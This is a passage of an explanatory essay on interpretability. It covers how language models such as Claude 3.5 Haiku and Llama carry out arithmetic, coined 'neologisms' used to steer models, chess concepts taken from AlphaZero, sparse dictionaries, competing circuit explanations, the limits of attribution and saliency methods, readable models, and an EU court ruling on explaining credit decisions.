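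People also memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but they then carry the 1 and add the tens. Haiku has no separate step for carrying, although it describes one when asked. The rough path only has to be accurate enough to select the right tens digit.

The memorised table is there because a single weighted sum isn't enough, as with the hallway light. A unit that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So a single layer can't get directly from two numbers to "the sum is 5". Features for particular combinations, such as "6 plus 9", provide the intermediate step.

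The researchers tested the graph by suppressing parts of it. Without the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. These results support the claim that a separate path controls the last digit, but they also show that nobody can yet say exactly what that path computes when part of it is missing.

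Haiku also uses the "6 plus 9" feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

The helix and the bag of rules partly describe the same thing. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" is a rule, and it also repeats every 10 numbers, like one of the circles. Other features that matter in Haiku respond to results that begin with 9 or 95. These don't repeat at regular intervals, so the circles can't fully describe them.

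The two accounts differ in how briefly the criterion could be stated. If the helix were the full explanation, nine quantities and a rule for adding angles would be enough, but if the model relies on many separate rules, the statement has to list them. In a smaller model that Anthropic studied alongside Haiku, 2,931 features were prominent in sums of two-digit numbers. A reader could understand most of these features individually and still be unable to keep the full list in mind.

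### Six months after August

Language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle, with January next to December. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. It could instead have turned the circle by six steps, as the small networks do with their numbers.

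The evidence comes from swapping parts of Llama's representations between questions. Feucht and colleagues inserted the part that holds the result of 6 + 8 into questions about months. Llama then answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also inserted the result from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases, Llama gave the number that this account predicts, such as 14, or that number plus 100. At this point Llama still distinguishes 9 from 21, although both end up as September. The answer appears on the circle of months only several layers later.

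Llama does most of the addition with 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Accuracy was still 86% when all the other units in the layer were removed instead. The 28 units form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Llama also uses them to add months, weekdays and hours. Removing only the two units that track whether the sum is odd or even shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

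Llama represents the months in a circle but doesn't use the circle to add, so anyone who inferred its procedure from the shape of its representations alone would have got it wrong. The corrected account also has gaps. The researchers could change Llama's answers through the waves alone only by making the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use something else. They studied only one model and only questions that require counting forwards.

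They also haven't traced how 14 becomes February, and this conversion seems to cause many of Llama's mistakes. When Llama got a question about months wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the number it had computed internally was still correct in 63% of the tests. Llama also fails at arithmetic modulo 12 when asked to do it explicitly, so it must get from 14 to February some other way.

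## Why is a learned criterion hard to put into words?

We can write the criterion of the small networks that add with angles in one line, but only because mathematicians had already named the cosine. Much of what larger models respond to has no name. People may learn to recognise it from examples and still be unable to describe it. A description in familiar terms may be too long to use, and several different descriptions may fit the same model equally well.

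### New words for machine concepts

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a neural network whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that such names mislead, because people assume the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment. They would use a new label, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

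One proposal is to coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts, including those with no human counterpart. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words like "fork" and "pin". Words can also be combined into new ones, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". But a new word needs the right level of detail. A word for one exact pattern of activity in a network would almost never apply again, and a word as broad as "thing" wouldn't help anyone understand a particular model.

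Hewitt and colleagues agree that people may be able to explain any concept in words they already have, but expect some of the explanations to be long and cumbersome. So they argue only that using existing words takes too long, which is weaker than the claim in their title. They also accept that people can use a new word to refer to a concept without understanding it.

Researchers can create a new word for a model by adding a token to its vocabulary, using it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and training only that token's vector on examples of the answers they want. In one experiment, they trained such a word on the ratings that Google's Gemma gave its own answers. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely ___" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not ___" answers. Someone can use this word to get answers that Gemma rates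 highly without knowing what Gemma's ratings depend on.

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms to find out what the word meant to the model. One of them was "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never received the trained word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it shortens models' answers, but people see no connection between the word and short answers.

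The experiment was informal, and it compared a request using "lack" with no added request, so the odd phrasing may have shortened the answers by itself. Odd phrasing is probably not the whole explanation, because in a later test a request for a "record" answer didn't shorten Gemma's answers.

The later tests covered seven concepts. For each one, the researchers replaced the trained word with Gemma's description of it and measured how far Gemma's answers moved from its usual ones (0%) towards the training examples (100%). For the longer descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction.

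| What the trained word asks for | Trained word | Best single synonym | Longer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| Flattery | 103% | 33% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 24% | 127% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 5% | 32% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 39% | 83% |

The longer descriptions usually worked well. This may be partly due to Gemini, whose input showed how Gemma was writing as well as what it wrote about the word. Many of the one-word synonyms seem to be left over from training. For example, the vector for the "like" word started out as the vector for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

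Odd synonyms don't always appear. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words for another model, Mistral 7B. The model gave sensible synonyms for both, such as "brief" for short answers and "childlike" for answers aimed at children. It also sometimes described the second word with invented words like "poornessily", perhaps in a failed attempt to write the new token.

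Nearly all of these concepts already have English names, so the researchers could tell whether a description was right. They could also have asked for the answers in plain English. When Park and colleagues did so for short answers, it worked about as well as the new word. A new word helped more with a property that people can't easily see, which is whether Gemini assigns an answer a higher probability than its usual answer. That word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples.

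### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also learn a concept from examples, as children learn what a dog is. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people don't have and an attempt to teach them to four of the world's best players.

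AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took its representations of the positions along the continuation it preferred and along some that it rejected. They then looked for directions, using as few coordinates as possible, along which the preferred positions lay further than the rejected ones, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept. To favour ideas AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

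The researchers next tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in such positions. They kept a concept only if practice on some examples helped that version with new ones, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because directions from human games could describe them at least as well as directions from AlphaZero's games.

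The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
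|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's examples and 24 of 51 after. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and got worse for two. The study had four players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The article's main text describes no comparison group who studied other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely for players of their strength. They did make such a comparison with the student programs, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

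One of the concepts is hard to put into words. In a puzzle for it, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, a queen sacrifice works a few moves later, and without it White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to give up a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers loosely describe the shared idea as using tactical threats for long-term ends, but say it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

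Examples can teach part of a criterion without anyone stating it. A grandmaster who learns from AlphaZero's examples in this way gains a skill that is as hard to describe as AlphaZero's. If both play correct moves, that doesn't show that they are using the same idea.

### Naming the parts of a representation

Four world champions can study only a few concepts. A sparse dictionary, like the ones Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, is an attempt to break a model's whole representation into parts that people can name. *Position* (2025) describes the most common kind, the sparse autoencoder. It approximates each representation x as a sum of fixed directions d, each multiplied by a strength z:

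x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The number of directions, M, can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but nearly all the strengths must be zero for any one input. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths' absolute values, |z₁| + … + |z_M|, which pushes most strengths to zero. The directions are usually easier to name than the coordinates, because superposition mixes many features in each coordinate.

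A person, or more often a language model, reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a way to score labels called detection, in which a language model reads the label and predicts whether a given passage activates the feature. The score depends on which passages are in the test. If the passages that don't activate the feature are random prose, the label "numbers" could score almost as well as "sums that end in 5", even though it would be a poor guide to what the model does with arithmetic.

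To measure how much of the model the dictionary captures, researchers replace the original representation with the dictionary's approximation and let the model continue. Suppose the average loss is normally 3, rises to 10 if the representation is all zeros, and is 3.35 with the approximation. The dictionary has then recovered (10 − 3.35) / (10 − 3) = 95% of the loss. But the loss for each token is −ln p, so an extra 0.35 means that the probability of the correct next token has typically fallen by about 30%. Even if every feature in the dictionary were labelled perfectly, the labels would describe a noticeably worse model than the original.

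Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error such dictionaries leave, meaning the part of a representation they fail to reconstruct. A weighted sum of the original representation's coordinates predicted about half of the error and over 90% of its size. The unpredicted half seems to contain fewer features that the dictionary has yet to learn, so a larger dictionary may not remove it. This half still accounted for a proportional share of the increase in the model's loss. A better way of choosing the features' strengths reduced it very slightly, and using the dictionaries of earlier layers reduced it more.

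Even a perfect dictionary of a model's features would leave out how they interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that features describe a representation in isolation, while many behaviours come from interactions between components across layers. A hundred active features form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax". For line breaks, they reduced it by treating Haiku's ten counting features as one curve, so that a single rotation could replace many separate connections.

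Gurnee and colleagues could find that curve because the number of characters in a line is a familiar quantity. They warn that describing features this way takes researchers a lot of time and is difficult for concepts that don't run along a known scale. For example, nobody knows what scale to use for AlphaZero's idea about the bishop.

Grouping a model's parts into larger components makes a description shorter but can remove informative detail. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single units distinguished one task from another, but they varied between examples of the same task.

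### Many explanations for one light

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three units to control a hallway light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The task seems too simple to allow rival explanations of how the network does it. The researchers searched for explanations exhaustively, which is only possible in a network this small.

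First they looked for circuits that still got every case right when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its units as logical steps, such as "at least one switch is up" or "both are up", that fit the units' activity. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in all.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and looking for it in the network. Several formulas describe the light's behavior. One is "at least one switch is up, but not both", and another is "the first is up and the second is down, or the reverse". For each formula, the researchers looked for units that could represent its steps, and checked that changing those units altered the output as the formula implied. They tested only two formulas but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

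Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a hypothetical network whose outputs can be explained by more than one small circuit. The network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does one with only B. They are equally small, so simplicity can't decide between them. Setting A to 0 in the full network leaves the output right because B still works, but the A-only circuit would then always output 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the B-only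 circuit in the same way, which leaves the circuit that contains both units.

Language models have such backups too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, he chose 12 units and replaced their activity with that from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "France". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer to the correct one. Twelve random units never had this effect. He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few units were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common each had this effect. Someone who found either subset first might have reported it as the place where the model takes the second step.

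*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and gives a general reason to expect this. A large network contains so many combinations of parts that some of them must add up to nearly the same scores. If the winning output has a clear lead, the small differences don't change the decision.

Different circuits may still be partial descriptions of one procedure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words that ranged from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each worked about equally well on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a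 difference in small networks that used two separate rules. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, so the result may depend on the task or on how researchers search for circuits.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different entities but make identical predictions. All 45,500 explanations are equally good for someone who only wants to know whether the light will be on. The choice between them matters when someone edits the network or gives it untested inputs, because the explanations can then make different predictions.

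### Does a short description have to exist?

Méloux and colleagues note that researchers who look for procedures inside a network assume that a simpler algorithm can explain what the network does. If they are right, today's long lists of features are a temporary problem. Otherwise, some criteria have no description shorter than the model itself.

The space a model's parameters take up sets an upper limit on how long a description of its criterion needs to be. If each of the lender's 1,761 parameters takes four bytes, the network fits in about seven kilobytes, as much as two or three pages of text, but even a file that short is unreadable. A model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, as much as about 30,000 books.

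Some criteria can't be shortened much. If someone trained a network to reproduce a thousand past lottery draws, any exact description of it would have to contain the draws. Large language models are partly like this. Haiku's prediction of a year for volume 36 of *Polymer* depends on when the journal began, and no general rule yields that date. A complete account of such a model would have to include an encyclopedia's worth of facts, even if each were easy to state. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that the world, and networks that model it, are too complex for exact descriptions to be concise.

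This leaves open whether particular behaviours, such as adding or judging a chess position, have short descriptions. The successes so far, such as the one-line formula for the addition networks, suggest that they do. But people already had short rules for addition and line breaks, so we would most expect to find short procedures there. AlphaZero's chess is a fairer test, and there the researchers produced only examples and a loose summary. If the bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic is right, a model can learn a long list of heuristics even for a task that has a short rule.

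Better evidence for the first view would be a short description of a behaviour that nobody knew how to describe before, if that description could replace the part of the model that produces it without making the model worse. It would also help if separate teams using different methods arrived at the same description, or if descriptions grew more slowly than the models they described. Evidence for the second view would be a description that needed ever more rules for each small gain in agreement with the model, even as the tools improved. Some of the dictionary error remains even with larger dictionaries, which may be an early sign that the second view is right, or may only mean that a sum of directions is the wrong form for the description.

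It is easier to show that a learned criterion has a good description than to show that it has none. Finding a good description shows that one exists for the behaviour it covers, but a failed search may have missed one. If a description can be any computer program, mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the length of the shortest one.

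## Do explanations of single decisions reveal the criterion?

A refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender's network refused her and what would change the result. She doesn't need a description of the whole network. The most widely used explanation methods answer such questions one decision at a time. Their explanations are short and use variables the applicant knows, so they do well on two of the four tests for a useful statement. They do less well on the other two, agreeing with the model and predicting its decisions in new cases, because very different criteria can produce the same explanation.

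### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution scores each input variable's contribution to one output, relative to a baseline. The baseline can be a single reference input or an average over many. In a weighted sum, a variable's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. Under the lender's three-variable formula, an applicant who earns €40,000, owes 20% of that and has one late payment scores −0.6, so the lender refuses her. Suppose the average applicant earns €36,000, owes 30% of that and has 0.5 late payments, which gives a score of −0.8. Compared with that average, her income adds 0.2, her lower debt adds 0.4 and her late payment subtracts 0.4. These contributions sum to 0.2, the difference between the two scores.

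In a network, the effect of one variable depends on the others, so it isn't obvious how to divide up the difference. The usual answer comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how partners could share the gains from a joint venture. Start from the baseline, switch the variables one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how much each switch changes the output. The result depends on the order of the switches, so average over all possible orders. For variable j out of p variables, this gives

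φ_j = sum over S of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of variables that leaves out j, |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the output when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before j. For the lender's network with twenty inputs, the formula requires the output for 1,048,576 combinations, so SHAP, the best-known software for computing these values, usually estimates them from a sample. A related method, Integrated Gradients, moves all the variables together from the baseline to the applicant's values and adds up each one's effect along the way.

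The second kind of explanation is a simple model fitted near one case. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with closer copies counting for more. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation, and they depend heavily on what counts as close. In the hallway-light network, the value that determines whether the light is on rises from 0 to 1 as the first switch goes up, then falls back to 0 as the second follows. When both switches are 40% of the way up, a fit to very close points gives each switch a weight of 1. A fit to points spread evenly over all positions of the two switches gives each a weight of 0, because the rise and the fall cancel out.

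A counterfactual explanation, the third kind, gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the outcome. The refused applicant would have got the loan with just over €12,000 more income, with slightly more than 15 percentage points less debt, or without the late payment. Which change is smallest depends on how we choose to compare euros, percentage points and missed payments. The lender can check any of these changes by running the model once on the changed application. The method suits loans better than photographs, because the smallest change that alters a photograph's output is usually an adversarial example, which is too faint to see and doesn't give a useful reason for the decision.

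### What attribution loses

Consider two models with two inputs. Model A multiplies them, and model B averages them.

| Input (x1, x2) | Model A: x1 · x2 | Model B: 0.5 · x1 + 0.5 · x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of x1 at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, is the change in output from switching x1 from 0 to 1, averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched. In model A, switching x1 first changes nothing and switching it second adds 1, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In model B, switching x1 adds 0.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 0.5. By symmetry, x2 gets 0.5 in both models. Integrated Gradients also gives each input 0.5 in both models.

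Now suppose x1 means that the applicant has a steady job and x2 that she has a guarantor, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0.4. Model A requires both, while model B requires only one. An applicant with a job and a guarantor would get the same attributions from both models, so she couldn't tell from them whether she would still be approved without the guarantor. A counterfactual would show this, because losing either one changes the decision under A, but only losing both changes it under B.

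The attribution reduced four outputs to two numbers, so it had to lose some information. For the lender's network, twenty numbers would replace more than a million. This matters to the applicant only if she needed the lost information.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in *PNAS*) that flexible models include pairs like A and B for practically any question about what would happen if a variable changed.

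Two models each take a single input, income, and the baseline is €20,000. The first model's score is −0.8 at the baseline and rises by 0.05 for every extra €1,000. The second model's score also starts at −0.8, but rises slightly faster to a peak of 0.3 at €38,000, then falls by 0.05 for every extra €1,000. Both models give an applicant on €40,000 a score of 0.2, so income gets an attribution of 1.0 in both. But a small pay rise would increase her score under the first model and lower it under the second. The attribution compares her with someone on €20,000, and this comparison barely constrains what the model does just above €40,000.

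The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, then each variable's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions about the setting:

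- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the question is about.
- The available models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a different, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but weighted sums aren't.

Under these conditions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Suppose an applicant uses a rule of thumb to judge from the attributions whether more income would hurt her. If she is right at least 80% of the time for every model where it would, then for some models where more income would help her, she still concludes at least 80% of the time that it would hurt.

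This result describes the worst case, and the models that training produces might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. The first is a calculation for a simple family of models, a·x² − x. With a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and rising. If the baseline values average zero and their squares average 0.75, the average baseline output is 0.75, so the attribution is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Anyone who takes the negative sign to mean that a larger x would lower the output is wrong. When a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign is wrong in this sense in about 31% of cases for this baseline.

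The second is an experiment on real data. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five standard tabular datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one variable up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded what the network did. They then checked whether attributions would have revealed whether raising or lowering the variable was better, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing almost everywhere. Simpler local methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably, and no method did much better than chance on the images. The image results are less relevant to practice, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate variable and people who look at a heat map rarely ask about one pixel.

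Attributions divide up a difference from a baseline, and they did so correctly for A and B. One could argue that nobody should use them to predict the effect of a change, but people do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. In general, a variable with an attribution of zero can still change the output.

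Another reply, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), accepts the result and proves a separate limit on attributions. This limit applies to very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and the paper argues that it is more surprising because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues needs complicated models. The paper proposes scoring groups of variables together instead. A grouped attribution could give model A's output of 1 to the pair and nothing to either variable alone, which would distinguish A from B. But such explanations can get long, since twenty variables form 190 pairs and about a million groups of all sizes.

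Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a raise would help, for example, one can change the income and look at the score. They calculate that if the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten given pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this method works for narrow questions but not for mapping the whole criterion.

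### Image maps that survive a randomised model

For photographs, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the decision. These maps often look convincing. In a photograph of a bird on a branch, for example, the bird may be lit up and the branch dark. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on the model at all.

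The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Each replacement destroys more of what the network learned, so a saliency map that reflects the network's criterion should change. The maps did change for plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, and for GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random.

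The second test trained networks on scrambled labels. They memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. So nothing they had learned about a picture of the digit 0 concerned the digit's shape. Yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to an explanation of medical scans that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

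Integrated Gradients maps still visibly showed the bird after several layers had been randomised, but their pattern of positive and negative scores stopped matching the original almost as soon as the randomising began. The bird stayed visible partly because the method multiplies each pixel's distance from a baseline by a measure of the model's sensitivity to that pixel. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map of any network. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

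A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), counts only two methods that fully passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a good map for a trained network and a poor map for a random one may both outline that object because nothing else is there. Its experiments therefore used images with several objects and trained networks on labels that depended on only one of them. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained networks looked different from its maps for random ones.

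The objection shows that Guided Backpropagation can sometimes reflect the model. But the method's maps of ordinary photographs are no easier to trust, because a viewer can't tell whether a map reflects the network or just the outlines in the photograph. A method that passes the original tests may also still be wrong, since a map can change with the weights and yet highlight the wrong pixels. Even a perfect map shows only locations. If it highlights a cat's flank, the network might be responding to the outline, the fur or a pattern too faint to see.

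### When methods disagree

A lender or hospital can run several explanation methods on the same decision, and the methods often give different answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. At (2, 1), model A outputs 2. A gradient ranks x2 above x1, because a small increase in x2 raises the output twice as much as an equal increase in x1. Shapley values from a baseline of (0, 0) give each variable 1. The gradient describes the effect of small changes around (2, 1), while the Shapley values divide the change in output from the baseline between the two variables. A data scientist who expects both methods to measure "importance" will see a contradiction.

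*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree more, to a degree the developer controls. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. For example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about A and B, but neither method distinguishes A from B.

### Models simple enough to read

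The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for important decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones. She reasoned that if an explanation always agreed with the model, it would itself be a readable model, and the lender could use it and discard the original. Any other explanation is wrong about some applicants, and nobody knows in advance which.

The standard example used to argue for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that a neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, trained on the same data to produce written rules, had learned the rule Lipton cites, that asthma lowers a patient's risk. A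 hospital that sent asthma patients home because of this rule would have denied them the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers could have corrected for asthma in the network too, but they worried that the network might have learned other patterns of this kind that no written rule had revealed. They judged it too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. An attribution might have helped, since it would probably have shown asthma counting in a patient's favour, but only if someone had looked at patients with asthma and found the result odd.

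Caruana and colleagues then built a model that keeps most of a network's flexibility in a form that people can inspect:

score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a limited number of terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that can take any shape and be drawn as a chart. The terms for pairs are drawn as coloured grids. Model A would appear as a grid that is zero unless both inputs are present, and model B as two straight lines, so the charts would clearly distinguish the two models that attribution confuses. On records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and is much harder to read. This model too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time doctors could see the term and change it.

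Researchers disagree about whether readable models are usually less accurate. Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and that random forests, which he had invented, were excellent for accuracy but terrible for simplicity. Rudin calls the conflict a myth, at least for tables of data whose variables have a plain meaning. One of her examples is a learned rule that predicts whether people arrested in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that can use more than a hundred items of information.

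She supports this with the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well. She argues that these models are likely to include a simple one. The argument is most convincing where outcomes are hard to predict by any method, as with rearrests and probably loans, because a complicated model has little to find in such data and what it finds may be noise.

The argument for using interpretable models is weaker for photographs and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing and no short formula is nearly as accurate as a network. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest that limiting models to patterns people can see would reduce accuracy, because some of the patterns that help a network classify photographs are invisible to people. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify a label by pointing to similar parts of training pictures, such as the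 head of another bird. Their accuracy came within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. But they measure similarity in a learned representation, so a person can see which two heads the model treats as alike without learning in what respect.

A readable criterion can still be unlike a human one, but people can notice the difference while they can still do something about it.

### European law: a right to the procedure "actually applied"

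Several laws require reasons for automated or partly automated decisions, but their requirements differ. The most demanding one appears in the Austrian credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), which also shows how badly an explanation can go wrong even without a neural network. A customer was refused a phone contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's assessment treated her as unable to pay. The company told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

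An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice of the EU instead held that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how, even if the calculation is complex. If the formula is a trade secret, the company must show it to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

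The judgment also suggests that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. Current methods can produce such an explanation for a network as well as for a weighted sum, and an authority with access to the model can verify it.

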